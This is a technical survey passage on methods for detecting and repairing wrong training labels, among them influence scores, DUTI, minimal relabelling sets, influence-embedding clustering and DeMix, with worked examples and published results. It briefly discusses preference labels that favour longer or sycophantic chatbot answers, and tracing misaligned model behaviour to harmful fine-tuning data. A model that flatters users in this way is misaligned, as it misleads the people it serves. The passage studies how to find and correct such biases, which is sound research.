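| Whole-example influence | 35.4% | not applicable |
| Segment influence | 97.9% | 85.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.5% | 83.3% |

Nearest neighbours did nearly as well as segment influence (87.5% against 97.9%) without using gradients. The percentages fit a sample of 48 mistakes, in which case the two methods differ by only five mistakes. However, the neighbour search had to retrieve one similar word with each label, so the user must already suspect that the labels conflict. Segment influence found the conflicting pair without requiring that suspicion. Retrieving the least similar word, as a counterpart to the most harmful example, turned up no doses.

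These figures measure how often a developer would notice the conflict. Recall is unknown because nobody counted how many of the wrong dose labels each method would find.

### One class mistaken for another

Jørgensen and colleagues tested a simpler systematic error in February 2026. They took the 5,842 fours and 5,949 nines from a standard set of handwritten digits, relabelled a random 20% of the nines as fours, and trained a small network to tell the two apart. They chose this network from several because the wrong labels harmed it most clearly. They computed each training image's influence score using a diagonal approximation of the Hessian, and averaged it over all the test images the network got wrong.

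A cut-off of 0.5 flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels (about 1,070) and 0.40% of the correct ones (about 42), a precision of 96%. For one misclassified test image, the ten most harmful training images were all mislabelled nines.

Precision would be lower in most real datasets, because the wrong labels here made up a tenth of the data. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the two detection rates stay the same,

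precision = 0.9e / (0.9e + 0.004(1 − e)).

| Share of labels that are wrong | Precision |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 0.5% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 18% |

With 100,000 labels and 500 of them wrong, the method would flag 450 wrong labels and 398 correct ones. A person could check those 848 labels in a day or two, so the list would still be very useful. Deleting everything on it automatically would throw away almost as many good examples as bad ones. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because Jørgensen and colleagues could see which labels were wrong when they compared cut-offs. With fewer wrong labels, the network would also make fewer mistakes that could serve as reference cases.

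The signal was weaker on their chest X-rays, where 20% of the patients with fluid around the lungs had the wrong label. Mislabelled scans still tended to score higher, but many correctly labelled scans also had high scores. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans were mislabelled. If about half the scans showed fluid, ten scans chosen at random would include one mislabelled scan on average, so three is better than chance, but this is only one case. Some of the other harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned the complex images well, and that using only the last layer's Hessian may have made the scores less reliable.

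They didn't compare influence with simpler rankings on either dataset. Four fifths of the nines kept their correct label, so ranking by training loss might have found many of the mislabeled ones too. The digit results show that influence scores can find errors that all go in one direction, but they don't show that the reference cases made this possible.

### Biased choices between two answers

Preference labels record which of two chatbot answers a person judged to be better. Developers use them to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the chatbot's training. Annotators can make systematic errors, such as choosing the longer or more flattering answer regardless of its quality. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately added both kinds of error to data that Anthropic had collected on helpful answers.

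They took 15,000 pairs of answers. In a fifth of the pairs, they switched the label to the longer answer wherever the annotator had preferred the shorter one, which made 6.56% of all labels wrong. In a separate experiment, they used language models to rate how sycophantic each answer was and switched 4.17% of the labels to the more sycophantic answer. They trained Llama-3-8B as a reward model on each dataset. The reference cases were 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter and 171 in which it was less sycophantic.

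| Measure | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve, influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Average precision, influence | 0.237 | 0.121 |
| Average precision, low model confidence in the label | 0.094 | 0.064 |
| Average precision, random order | 0.066 | 0.042 |
| Share of correct labels flagged to find 80% of the wrong ones | 33.6% | 51.1% |

Influence was clearly the best of the rankings tested, but the inspector would still have to check many correctly labeled pairs. To find 80% of the wrong labels in the length experiment, he would have to check about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only 14% of them would be mislabeled. In the sycophancy experiment, he would have to check more than half the data, and only about 6% of it would be mislabeled.

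Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro which answer was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence found more of the wrong labels than either model, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how current language models would do.

The results depended heavily on the choice of reference cases. When Min and colleagues used pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.800 to 0.202, as if the ranking had been almost exactly reversed. The labels in these pairs were not planted errors. The scores probably pick out mainly labels that favour longer answers, and the reference set determines whether those labels look harmful or helpful. Min and colleagues also suspect that the scores respond more to length than to quality.

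Flagging every label that favours the longer answer would catch all the planted errors, but also many correct labels. Based on how often the original annotators preferred the longer answer, this rule's area under the ROC curve would be roughly 0.65 to 0.7. Influence scores 0.800, so it must use more than length. But anyone who can assemble the right reference set already has a good idea of what the bias is, and could try a simple rule like this first.

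The reference cases should also resemble the training data. The area under the curve fell to 0.620 when the reference cases were 145 pairs from another dataset, which had more varied prompts and answers written by a newer model. As before, the better answer in these pairs was the shorter one.

Min and colleagues then searched the original labels, which had no planted errors. Four people, two of them from the research team, re-judged the 100 most harmful pairs and 100 random pairs without seeing the recorded labels.

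| Pairs | Judges disagreed with the label | Judges agreed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Influence therefore identifies real questionable labels as well as planted ones. The gain over random selection is modest for sycophancy, because a third of the randomly chosen labels were also disputed.

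In a further experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an annotator who consistently applies the wrong rule. They described each answer by its correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated expert and a simulated non-expert weighed these qualities differently, so they agreed on only 73% of 8,218 pairs. The researchers scored the non-expert's labels on 432 pairs that the expert had labelled, and split them into a more harmful and a less harmful half. They then found the weights that best separated the two halves. When the non-expert used these weights, its agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%. Since only 27% of the labels were wrong, at least 46% of those in the more harmful half were correct. The scores still helped correct the non-expert's rule despite these false alarms, but the simulated annotators, unlike real ones, never made careless mistakes.

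A developer can compress a model's training gradients once and reuse them for each new mistake, which can make repeated searches fast. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours, but calculating the scores afterwards took only 92 seconds.

### Combining scores from many reference cases

Of the ways to combine scores, averaging over all the reference cases takes the least computation, because a program can add up the gradients of the reference cases first and then do only one calculation with the inverse Hessian. But scores with opposite signs can cancel, as Myrtakis and colleagues observed, and an average can hide an error that affects only a few cases.

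Suppose there are 100 reference cases, ten of them about sports teams. A mislabelled training example raises the loss by 1 on each of those ten and lowers it by 0.1 on each of the other 90. Another training example, which is correctly labelled but very unusual, raises the loss by 20 on one of the team cases and has no effect on the other 99.

| Way of combining | Mislabelled example | Unusual example |
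|---|---|---|
| Average over all 100 cases | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Average of the ten highest scores | 1 | 2 |
| Average over the ten team cases | 1 | 2 |
| Number of cases on which it is among the most harmful | 10 | 1 |

Ranked by its overall average of 0.01, the mislabelled example would be among thousands that hardly matter. Averaging the ten highest scores, as Jain and colleagues did for individual words, avoids this. Averaging over the team cases alone works equally well here. Counting cases, as Vitel and Chhabra's voting method does, is the only one of these approaches that ranks the mislabelled example above the unusual one. But counting ignores the size of each effect, so it could also rank highly an example that does slight harm everywhere.

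When the kind of mistake isn't known in advance, a developer can combine the scores class by class and keep the most harmful result, as the GD-class signal in the previous section does. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*. They reasoned that a wrong label mainly harms reference cases of the example's true class and has small, erratic effects on other classes.

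They support this with a calculation for the last layer. There, the product of two gradients has two factors, one for the similarity of the features and one for the errors in the predicted probabilities. Suppose there are K classes, and the model gives each example's recorded label the probability α and spreads the rest evenly. The second factor is then

K(1 − α)² / (K − 1) if the labels are the same, and

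−K(1 − α)² / (K − 1)² if they differ.

With ten classes, the factor is nine times smaller for examples with different labels than for examples with the same label. With two classes it is equally large for both, so its size is no reason to group examples by class. Nguyen and colleagues still found that grouping improved results on film reviews, which have only two classes. They also argue that feature similarity is more erratic between classes, which may explain this improvement.

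In tests with random label errors, grouping by class improved ordinary influence scores, TracIn and plain gradient products. On CoNLL, it raised the number of wrong labels found among words tagged "miscellaneous" from 2,584 to 3,614, and among organisations from 3,125 to 3,742. The gains for people and places were small. Grouping didn't help cosine-normalised scores. Because all the errors were random, these results don't show how much grouping helps with systematic errors. Someone tracing a single known mistake has already grouped the cases by choosing them.

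A few dozen reference cases seem to be enough. Nguyen and colleagues saw no clear trend between 10 and 1,000 reference cases per class. In Min and colleagues' experiments, performance levelled off at about 50 cases for length and 100 for sycophancy.

### Mistakes in a group's probabilities

A classifier can treat a group badly without producing a clear set of misclassified cases to trace back to training labels. Suppose a credit model gives some applicants an 80% chance of repaying, and 80% of the men among them repay but only 60% of the women. The model is then well calibrated for men but not for women.

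Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, trace this kind of failure by replacing the loss on a reference case with the calibration error G of a whole group S:

influence of z on the group's calibration = −∇G(S)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive score means that extra weight on z worsens the group's calibration. A variant of the score estimates the effect of changing z's label instead of its weight.

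To test the scores, they randomly flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels in datasets on topics such as income, employment and credit, then counted the wrong labels among the 50 highest-ranked examples. Their scores did 10–40% better than the alternatives. Ranking by training loss was ineffective, perhaps because the models had memorised wrong labels. But these datasets are so large that a list of 50 could contain only a very small share of the errors. The income data, for example, has 195,665 records.

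The experiment also flipped labels uniformly, so it doesn't test the use that seems to suit the method best, finding labels that are wrong mainly for one group. Adebayo and colleagues provide some indirect support for that use. They found that random errors in the training labels changed calibration more for the smallest group in each dataset than for the largest, and that an error rate of 5% could already have a significant effect. However, the reference group's labels need careful checking, because in one income task, flipping 10% of the test labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%, although the model was the same.

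### Adjusting the model to the trusted set

The last row of the ten-record table, where every score is zero, resembles what happens when a network memorises its training labels. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, studied this on photographs whose labels included real mistakes by human annotators. Once the network had fitted the faulty labels, ordinary influence scores were poor at finding them. During training, the scores' performance rose and fell with the network's accuracy on correctly labelled validation images. This suggests calculating scores at the checkpoint that does best on the trusted set rather than at the end of training.

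Ye and colleagues go further and continue training the network on the trusted set. They look for a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss on the trusted examples. Then they score each training example z by

∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where H is now the Hessian of the loss on the trusted set. The formula looks like self-influence, but both the parameters and the Hessian reflect the trusted labels instead of the suspect ones.

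In the ten-record example, further training on the trusted case moves t from 0.9 to 0. Each wrong record then scores 1 and the correct record scores 0. This works even if all ten labels are wrong, because they no longer determine t.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve for two versions of the ten-class photographs and for a similar dataset with 100 classes. One ten-class version has the worst labels, and the other has labels combined from several annotators.

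| Method | Ten classes, worst labels | Ten classes, combined labels | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence (LiSSA) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary influence, best checkpoint | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| TracIn | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Further training on the trusted set | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The same, with a flat minimum | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The improvement on real human errors is large. Almost all of it comes from the further training and the new formula, since the flat minimum adds at most 0.01. The new formula is needed because the gradients on the trusted set are close to zero after the further training, and ordinary influence scores then did worse than chance, with an area of 0.42.

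Ye and colleagues compared their method only with other influence estimates. Ranking the training examples by their loss under the adjusted model would use the same trusted labels with much less computation, and might work about as well. They also didn't separate scattered human errors from consistent ones.

The new score measures how strongly an example conflicts with the trusted set as a whole, so it no longer links a training label to any particular mistake. A developer could partly restore that link by adding many examples of the mistake to the trusted set. The set would probably need ordinary examples too, or the network might learn to label every sports report as if it contained only teams.

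## Finding groups of wrong labels and their common source

A mistake is hardest to trace when every similar training record has a wrong label. In the ten-record example, the model fits all ten wrong labels exactly and every influence score is zero, even though those labels together are the only cause of the mistake.

Influence scores estimate the effect of removing one record, and that effect is zero here, so a more accurate estimate wouldn't help. If a developer removes one of the ten records and retrains, the other nine still have the label 1, so t stays at 1. Removing nine records doesn't change t either.

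Changing one label from 1 to 0 does lower t, the mean of the labels, by 0.1, however well the model fits. After six changes, t is 0.4 and the predicted class changes from 1 to 0. Logistic regression behaves similarly. The gradient of its loss on an example with features x is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of class 1. If the recorded label y is 1, the gradient approaches zero as p approaches 1, but changing the label to 0 always adds x to the gradient.

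In real networks the gradients of memorised labels are tiny but not zero, and they still contain some information. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* rescales each gradient to keep only its pattern, meaning which parameters the example would change and in what proportion. It then gives the example the label of the class with the most similar average pattern, and flags the original label if the new one fits better. On the worst human labels for the ten-class photographs, its area under the ROC curve was 0.94 to 0.96 after the networks had memorised nearly every wrong label, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for loss, gradient length and self-influence. The flags caught 72% of the wrong labels on one network and 61% on another, with a precision of at least 97%.

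This method doesn't need a trusted set, but it computes the class averages from the recorded labels, so it should fail once most of the examples with a given label are mislabeled. It also checks each label separately.

### Searching for a set of corrections

Zhang and colleagues designed the loan and blurred-digit experiments from the first section to test DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), which looks for a whole set of label changes at once. The new labels should meet three requirements:

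1. A classifier retrained on them gets every trusted item right.
2. That classifier also predicts the new label of every training example.
3. As few labels as possible differ from the recorded ones.

Suppose all ten records are mislabeled and one trusted case has the same features and the correct label 0. Changing six labels would satisfy the first requirement. But the ten records have identical features, so no classifier can predict 0 for six of them and 1 for the other four. The second requirement therefore forces all ten labels to change, which is the correct repair.

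Trying every combination of labels is impossible for all but the smallest datasets. DUTI instead lets a label be a mixture, such as 70% toxic and 30% harmless, and turns the three requirements into penalties. Let δᵢⱼ be the weight of class j in the new label of example i, let wᵢ be the weight left on its recorded label, and let θ(δ) be the parameters that result from training on the new labels. With n training examples and m trusted items, DUTI minimises

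(1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ L(trusted item i, θ(δ)) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢⱼ L(xᵢ, j, θ(δ)) + (γ/n) Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ).

The number cᵢ expresses confidence in a trusted item (Zhang and colleagues set it to 100 throughout), and γ is the price of changing a label. The search goes as follows:

1. Start from the recorded labels, with γ just low enough to make some change worthwhile.
2. Calculate how the objective responds to each label weight. This requires the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to the labels, which comes from differentiating the condition that the training gradient is zero, as in the derivation of the influence score.
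3. Adjust the weights to lower the objective, retrain, and repeat until it stops falling.
4. Flag each example whose new label gives the most weight to a different class, and suggest that class as the correction.
5. Halve γ and continue until the list is longer than the inspector is willing to check. Examples flagged earlier rank higher.

Influence is the first-order approximation to this search. It takes the derivative of the first term alone, at the recorded labels, and ranks the examples by it without ever changing a label and looking again. (This version of influence measures the effect of changing a label instead of its weight, so it isn't zero for the ten records.)

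Three of the experiments used real data.

| Data | Training examples | Wrong labels | Trusted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | 340 | 96 | 40 |
| Income above or below a threshold | 1,000 | 218 | 40 |
| Blurred digits | 400 | 133 | 160 |

For the income data, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,000 men and treated its predictions as the true labels for another 500 men and 500 women, so any recorded label that disagreed counted as wrong. They withheld sex from the model being debugged, as they had withheld age in the loan experiment. On both datasets, DUTI's precision-recall curve was clearly better than those of influence and of a simple method that compares each label with the nearest trusted item. It also beat a method that seeks the most mutually consistent labelling, even though they told that method how many labels of each class were wrong.

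On the digits, influence was almost as good as DUTI at finding wrong labels, but DUTI was better at suggesting the right ones. DUTI corrected more than half of the 133 wrong labels within 200 attempts. Inspecting 200 of the 400 images at random would also find about half of the errors, so the useful part of this result is the suggested corrections. The trusted set was 40% as large as the training set, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report how well a classifier trained on the trusted digits alone would do.

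Zhang and colleagues' most informative test for consistent errors used artificial data with numerical labels. They drew 100 points from a sine curve with two peaks and turned the second peak upside down, which gave 24 points a wrong label and left no correct labels in that region. The three trusted points were near one side of the flipped peak. In their top 25 points, influence and the nearest-neighbour method found errors only near the trusted points and missed half of the wrong labels, while DUTI found errors across the whole peak. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the second requirement. Once DUTI has corrected the labels next to the trusted points, the wrong labels just beyond them no longer fit, so the corrections spread.

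This is good evidence that a few trusted examples can expose a region where every label is wrong, though only on a smooth curve with one input. The trusted examples also have to lie in or near the region. In an invented wizard-hiring example, the recorded decisions are unfair to well-educated graduates from non-magical families. If the trusted cases all come from old magical families, they agree with the biased classifier, so DUTI finds nothing to correct.

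DUTI is also slow because it retrains the classifier at every step. A single step can take minutes on large datasets, and the 2018 version could handle only thousands of training examples. Its derivation assumes a strongly convex training objective, which curves upwards in every direction and so has a single minimum. This rules out ordinary neural networks. A developer could apply DUTI to a simple classifier on top of a network's features, but features learned from the wrong labels may already reflect the error. DUTI will also propose label changes even when something other than wrong labels caused the mistake.

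### The fewest labels that would flip a prediction

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, ask a narrower question that is much cheaper to answer: what is the smallest set of training labels that, if changed, would reverse one particular prediction? For two classes, they estimate that changing example z's label from y to y′ moves the parameters by

(1/n) H⁻¹ (∇L(z, y) − ∇L(z, y′)).

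Multiplying this by the gradient of the predicted probability gives the estimated change in the prediction. Their algorithm sorts the training examples by this change and adds up the changes, largest first, until the total is enough to move the prediction across the threshold. In the ten-record example, each change is 0.1 and the algorithm stops after six records. For datasets of 7,000 to 21,000 examples, the algorithm took less than a third of a second per prediction on a laptop processor.

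Yang and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression on loan data and four text datasets. It found a set for 61% to 100% of the test cases, depending on the dataset. When they changed the labels in these sets and retrained, between 51% and 87% of the predictions flipped. The sets often contained less than 2% of the training data. The paper's summary overstates the results by claiming that changing fewer than 2% of labels can always flip a prediction. On student essays, only about 40% of all predictions flipped.

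Flipping a prediction takes many more removals than relabellings. On the loan data, the better of two earlier algorithms had to remove 440 examples on average, while relabelling needed 67. The ten-record example is the extreme case, where removing records never flips the prediction.

But labels that would flip a prediction if changed aren't necessarily wrong. In one test, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random and ran the algorithm on test cases that the resulting classifier misclassified.

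| Data | Flipped labels in an average set | Original labels in an average set | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 11.6 | 22.9 | 34% |
| Film reviews | 0.8 | 1.3 | 38% |
| Hate speech | 55.8 | 8.2 | 87% |

A random selection would have a precision of 30%, so the sets for loans and film reviews are hardly better than chance. Precision is much higher for hate speech, but only 11% of those texts were really hateful, so after the flips about 78% of the texts labelled hateful were mislabelled. If most of the classifier's mistakes were false alarms, picking texts labelled hateful would have done nearly as well.

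A test with consistent errors is more encouraging. Yang and colleagues gave a random 40% of loan applicants a meaningless tag X and the rest a tag Y, then changed the labels of 90% of the reliable applicants with tag X to "defaulter". On average, these planted errors made up 60% of the labels in the set for misclassified test applicants with tag X, and 23% for those with tag Y. Half the applicants in the data were defaulters, so the planted errors made up about 18% of all labels and about 47% of the "defaulter" labels among applicants with tag X. The sets point to the biased group, but someone who already suspected tag X could do almost as well by checking the "defaulter" labels in that group.

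The size of the set is useful because it shows how few labels a decision depends on. But the set can miss errors, since it includes only enough labels to flip the prediction, even if that leaves four of the ten records wrong. DUTI's second requirement removes this weakness.

### Grouping mistakes by their training causes

Both methods start from trusted cases that someone has already chosen, but a developer with hundreds of unexplained mistakes first has to work out which ones belong together. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups test cases by the training examples that influence them, so mistakes with similar causes in the training data end up together.

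The direct way is to list, for each test case, the influence of every training example on it, and then cluster the lists. With a million training examples, each list has a million entries. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate the inverse Hessian by a product Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M has only 100 columns and λ is a diagonal matrix. Each example z then gets an influence embedding of 100 numbers,

μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z, θ₀).

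The influence score of one example on another is the negative dot product of their embeddings. Wang and colleagues prove that test cases with similar embeddings also have similar influence scores across the whole training set, so they can run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the short embeddings. To explain a cluster, they add up its members' embeddings and retrieve the training examples that are most harmful to the total. They call these examples the cluster's opponents.

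If the gradients come from only the last layer, their dot product depends only on the errors in the predicted probabilities and the similarity of the features, as in the previous section. Two mistakes therefore fall into the same cluster if the model confuses the same classes and the inputs have similar features. An auditor does something similar by hand with a table of confusions.

With more layers the clusters can be less obvious. In one cluster of ImageNet pictures, a network had misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The opponents came from several classes but all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. (Wang and colleagues looked for these opponents among other test pictures, as a substitute for the training data.)

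They also tested the method on models trained on data with faulty labels in one class. The score is the share of a cluster's ten most typical members that belonged to the affected group of test cases. Domino, the best earlier method, relies on embeddings from a separate model.

| Data | Influence embeddings | Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical images | 0.73 | 0.58 |
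| Medical time series | 0.81 | 0.90 |

These scores measure how well the method finds the affected test cases, not how many of the wrong training labels appear among the opponents.

If a network has memorised its training labels, the method can probably still group misclassified test cases, because their gradients are large. But it probably won't identify the wrong labels behind them as opponents, because the memorised labels have gradients, and therefore embeddings, close to zero. In the ten-record example, the trusted case has an embedding of 1 and all ten wrong records have an embedding of 0.

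A cluster can also point to problems with the reference labels. In a collection of news articles, nine clusters contained 438 of the 475 mistakes made by a BERT model. One cluster had 139 articles, nearly all labelled as science and technology but classified as business. Typical articles covered Google's new search tool, Intel's profits and a bank's report on a maker of handheld computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong, but nobody rechecked them. The written definitions of the two classes might just as well have been unclear about such articles.

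Other methods group the training examples instead. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2021) introduces Gopher, which searches tabular data for the subsets most responsible for a model's bias and describes each one as a combination of conditions. A description might be "under 25 and renting", which is far quicker to understand than a list of 300 applicants. For text, *Concept Influence* (2026) groups training examples by meaning, using features from a language model's internal activity, and adds up the influence scores in each group. Its tests traced misaligned behaviour to harmful fine-tuning data, not to wrong labels. These sums also tend to misjudge the size of a group's effect, and if every member scores zero, so does the group.

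### Recognising the type of error

*DeMix* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the whole list of influences, but for each training example instead of each test case. Most methods reduce an example's influences on a validation set to a single number, such as their average. Deng and colleagues argue that the pattern of these influences shows what kind of fault the example has. A wrong label strongly harms validation cases that have similar features and correct labels, and barely affects the rest. A corrupted feature has weak, erratic effects. An example from an under-represented group strongly helps the few validation cases from the same group.

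DeMix trains a second classifier to recognise these patterns. Its developers take data they believe is clean, add errors of the three types, calculate the lists of influences, and use the known error types as training labels. They repeat the calculation with different validation cases and different models so the second classifier learns patterns that don't depend on either.

They tested it on 11 datasets, usually with half of the training examples corrupted. The F1 score, averaged over the three error types, was 22.61% higher than that of the earlier methods. On film recommendations, the score was 82.1, compared with 60.3 for a method that averages the influences and then uses clustering to infer the error type. Using only a tenth of the validation cases cut the running time from 35 minutes to under 7 and lowered the score by 0.2 points.

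The gain was much smaller on the ten-class photographs with real human label errors, 87.95 against 85.31. It was also modest on preference data for chatbots, where F1 for answer pairs with several faults was 19.03, compared with 16.09 for the older method. Deng and colleagues blame the poor quality of influence estimates in large models, but the model they fine-tuned has only about 500 million parameters, so size may not be the main reason.

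The DeMix paper gives systematic errors as its motivation, such as a faulty rule that mislabels a whole subgroup, so that none of its members looks unusual. But the label errors planted in its experiments were random flips, so the second classifier learned the pattern of scattered errors. An example from a thoroughly mislabelled subgroup has small influences on everything, which resembles the pattern for a corrupted feature or no fault at all. The paper also reports that F1 fell by only 2.15% when 30% of the supposedly clean data already had errors, but those errors were random too. The human errors in the photographs probably include some regular confusions between similar classes, so the small gain there is the best available evidence that DeMix works on consistent errors.

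Deng and colleagues then repaired the data and retrained. They replaced suspect labels, corrected unusual feature values and gave more weight to under-represented groups. For comparison, they discarded every flagged example instead. The first two rows of the table show accuracy, the third shows the area under the ROC curve, and the last shows how often the model's answers beat GPT-4's, all in percent.

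| Data | Clean | With errors | Best earlier method | DeMix, discarding | DeMix, repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85.8 | 75.3 | 79.3 | 82.9 | 84.9 |
| Bank customers | 90.5 | 81.5 | 85.6 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Film recommendations | 81.8 | 70.9 | 76.6 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Chatbot preferences | 27.2 | 24.4 | 25.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

In the first three rows, repairing recovered over 90% of the lost performance and discarding recovered 72% to 79%. The differences in the last row are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Since the repairs covered three kinds of fault, the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting labels.

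The label repair is unsuited to systematic errors. For classification, it replaces a suspect label with the most probable class according to models trained on other parts of the same data. As with confident learning, those models repeat any systematic error that the other parts share.

### From a group to its cause

None of these methods shows why a group of labels is wrong. To find the cause, a developer needs provenance, which is a record of the annotator, guideline version, or automatic rule each label came from.

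Suppose reviewers recheck a random 500 sports reports and find 60 wrong labels. One annotator made 48 of the errors but also labelled 400 of the reports, so their error rate is 12%, the same as for the other annotators. Now suppose the 100 reports labelled under the second version of the guidelines contain 50 of the errors, and the 400 labelled under the first version contain 10. The error rates are 50% and 2.5%, so the second version is the likely cause. The developer can correct the guidelines and recheck every sports report labelled under the second version, including those that no method flagged. A list of flagged errors wouldn't be enough for this comparison, because it leaves out most of the correct labels.

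Stanford DAWN describes how more detailed records of how data was labeled allow more precise debugging. With several labels per example, a program can estimate each source's accuracy from the disagreements between sources. Information such as which database a rule uses or where an annotator lives can show which sources are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. With the rules' code or the annotators' written reasons, a developer can find and correct the faulty step. However, the people who label the data have to spend more time documenting their work. In preliminary tests, more detail nearly always improved the final model, but on some datasets, such as one of mammograms, a less detailed record worked just as well.

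When several rules vote on each label, influence scores can use the record of those votes. In *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) split the loss on each training example into one term for each rule and class, and calculate an influence score for every term. Adding up a rule's scores over all examples gives the rule's influence, and adding up an example's scores gives the example's usual influence. Across 13 datasets, this method was 9% to 37% better than the alternatives at finding examples that a rule had mislabelled.

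The split also helps with the zero-score problem. Suppose three rules vote on each of the ten records, two for the wrong label 1 and one for the correct label 0, and the votes count equally. The model outputs t = 2/3, which matches each record's average label, so every record's gradient and influence score are zero. But each vote contributes a third of the record's loss and has a gradient of (t − vote)/3. On a trusted case with the label 0, each wrong vote scores +0.074 and each correct vote −0.148. These scores cancel within a record, but they still identify the two faulty rules. This works only if the rules disagree, because if all three vote for 1, every score is zero again.

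Human annotation rarely leaves such clear evidence of what caused the errors, so finding the cause often requires reading individual cases. In the auditing procedure from *When F1 Is Not Enough*, auditors compare each disputed case with the written rule. If the rule clearly supports the reference label, they attribute the error to the model. If the rule supports the model's prediction, or if similar documents have different reference labels, they attribute the error to the reference labels. They revise the rule only if the same problem with its wording recurs in most of the cases they review. For the news articles about technology companies, auditors would check what the guidelines say about a technology company's earnings before changing any of the 139 labels.

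Guidelines can also fall out of date. *AutoNLU* (2021), which describes tools for debugging a language-understanding system, reports that the set of labels often changes faster than the guidelines. Annotators who follow old instructions then make the same errors until someone updates the text. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) recommends version control for guidelines and a review loop in which annotators can ask about unclear requirements. It offers no remedy for omissions caused by fatigue.

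Repeated labels help separate such causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) adapts a statistical model from survey research that divides the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the annotator and the circumstances. If annotators disagree about the same items, those items are probably ambiguous. If one annotator differs from the others in a consistent way, that person may have misunderstood the task. If the same annotator gives the same item different labels on different days, inattention is the more likely cause.

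All these comparisons need at least two sources that disagree. If a single rule labelled every veiled insult as harmless, or if all the annotators followed the same mistaken instruction, the labels will look consistent however a developer divides them. The developer can still use the record of sources to find which rule or instruction to check against trusted examples, and which labels to recheck if it is wrong.

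## What removing or relabelling suspect points does to performance

A developer with a list of suspect labels can remove the examples, give them less weight in training, change their labels automatically, or send them to a person to relabel. The best choice depends mostly on precision, the share of labels on the list that are wrong.

### Break-even points

With two classes, changing a label automatically means flipping it. Suppose a developer flips k labels and a share p of them are wrong. The flips correct pk errors and create (1 − p)k new ones, so the number of errors falls by

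pk − (1 − p)k = (2p − 1)k,

which is positive only if p exceeds one half.

With more than two classes, the new label also has to be the right one. If a program picks the right class for a share q of the wrong labels, it corrects pqk errors and creates (1 − p)k, so its precision p must exceed 1/(1 + q) to reduce the number of wrong labels. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) compares two relabelling methods on news articles with 40% of labels wrong. One found the right class for 90% of the wrong labels it had detected, and the other for 57%. At those rates, the first needs a precision above 53% and the second above 64%.

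If a share p of k suspect labels is wrong, and a person who rechecks them all gets a share h wrong, the number of errors changes from pk to hk. Human review therefore reduces errors whenever h is below p. A reviewer with a 5% error rate reduces errors even if only one in ten of the suspect labels is wrong.

Removal creates no errors, but it discards (1 − p)k correct examples. To compare it with the other repairs, we need a measure that counts both errors and lost data. As an earlier section explained, with two classes and random errors, a training set with error rate e has to be about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as large as a correctly labelled one to perform as well. So n labels with that error rate are about as useful as n(1 − 2e)² correct ones. The table applies this measure to 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong, and a list of 100 suspects.

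| Repair | Wrong labels left, 40% precision | Worth in correct labels | Wrong labels left, 90% precision | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 640 | 100 | 640 |
| Remove | 60 | 676 | 10 | 860 |
| Halve the weight | 80 (weighted) | 675 | 55 (weighted) | 763 |
| Flip | 120 | 578 | 20 | 922 |
| Human with 5% errors | 65 | 757 | 15 | 941 |

For short lists, the same formula implies that removal helps if the precision p exceeds 1/4 + e/2, where e is the error rate, and that flipping the labels is better than removal if p exceeds 3/4 − e/2. At an error rate of 10%, a developer without human reviewers should leave the labels alone below a precision of 30%, remove the examples between 30% and 70%, and flip the labels above that. These thresholds overstate the benefit of removal if the correctly labelled examples on the list are rare ones, because the model then has few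 similar examples left to learn from.

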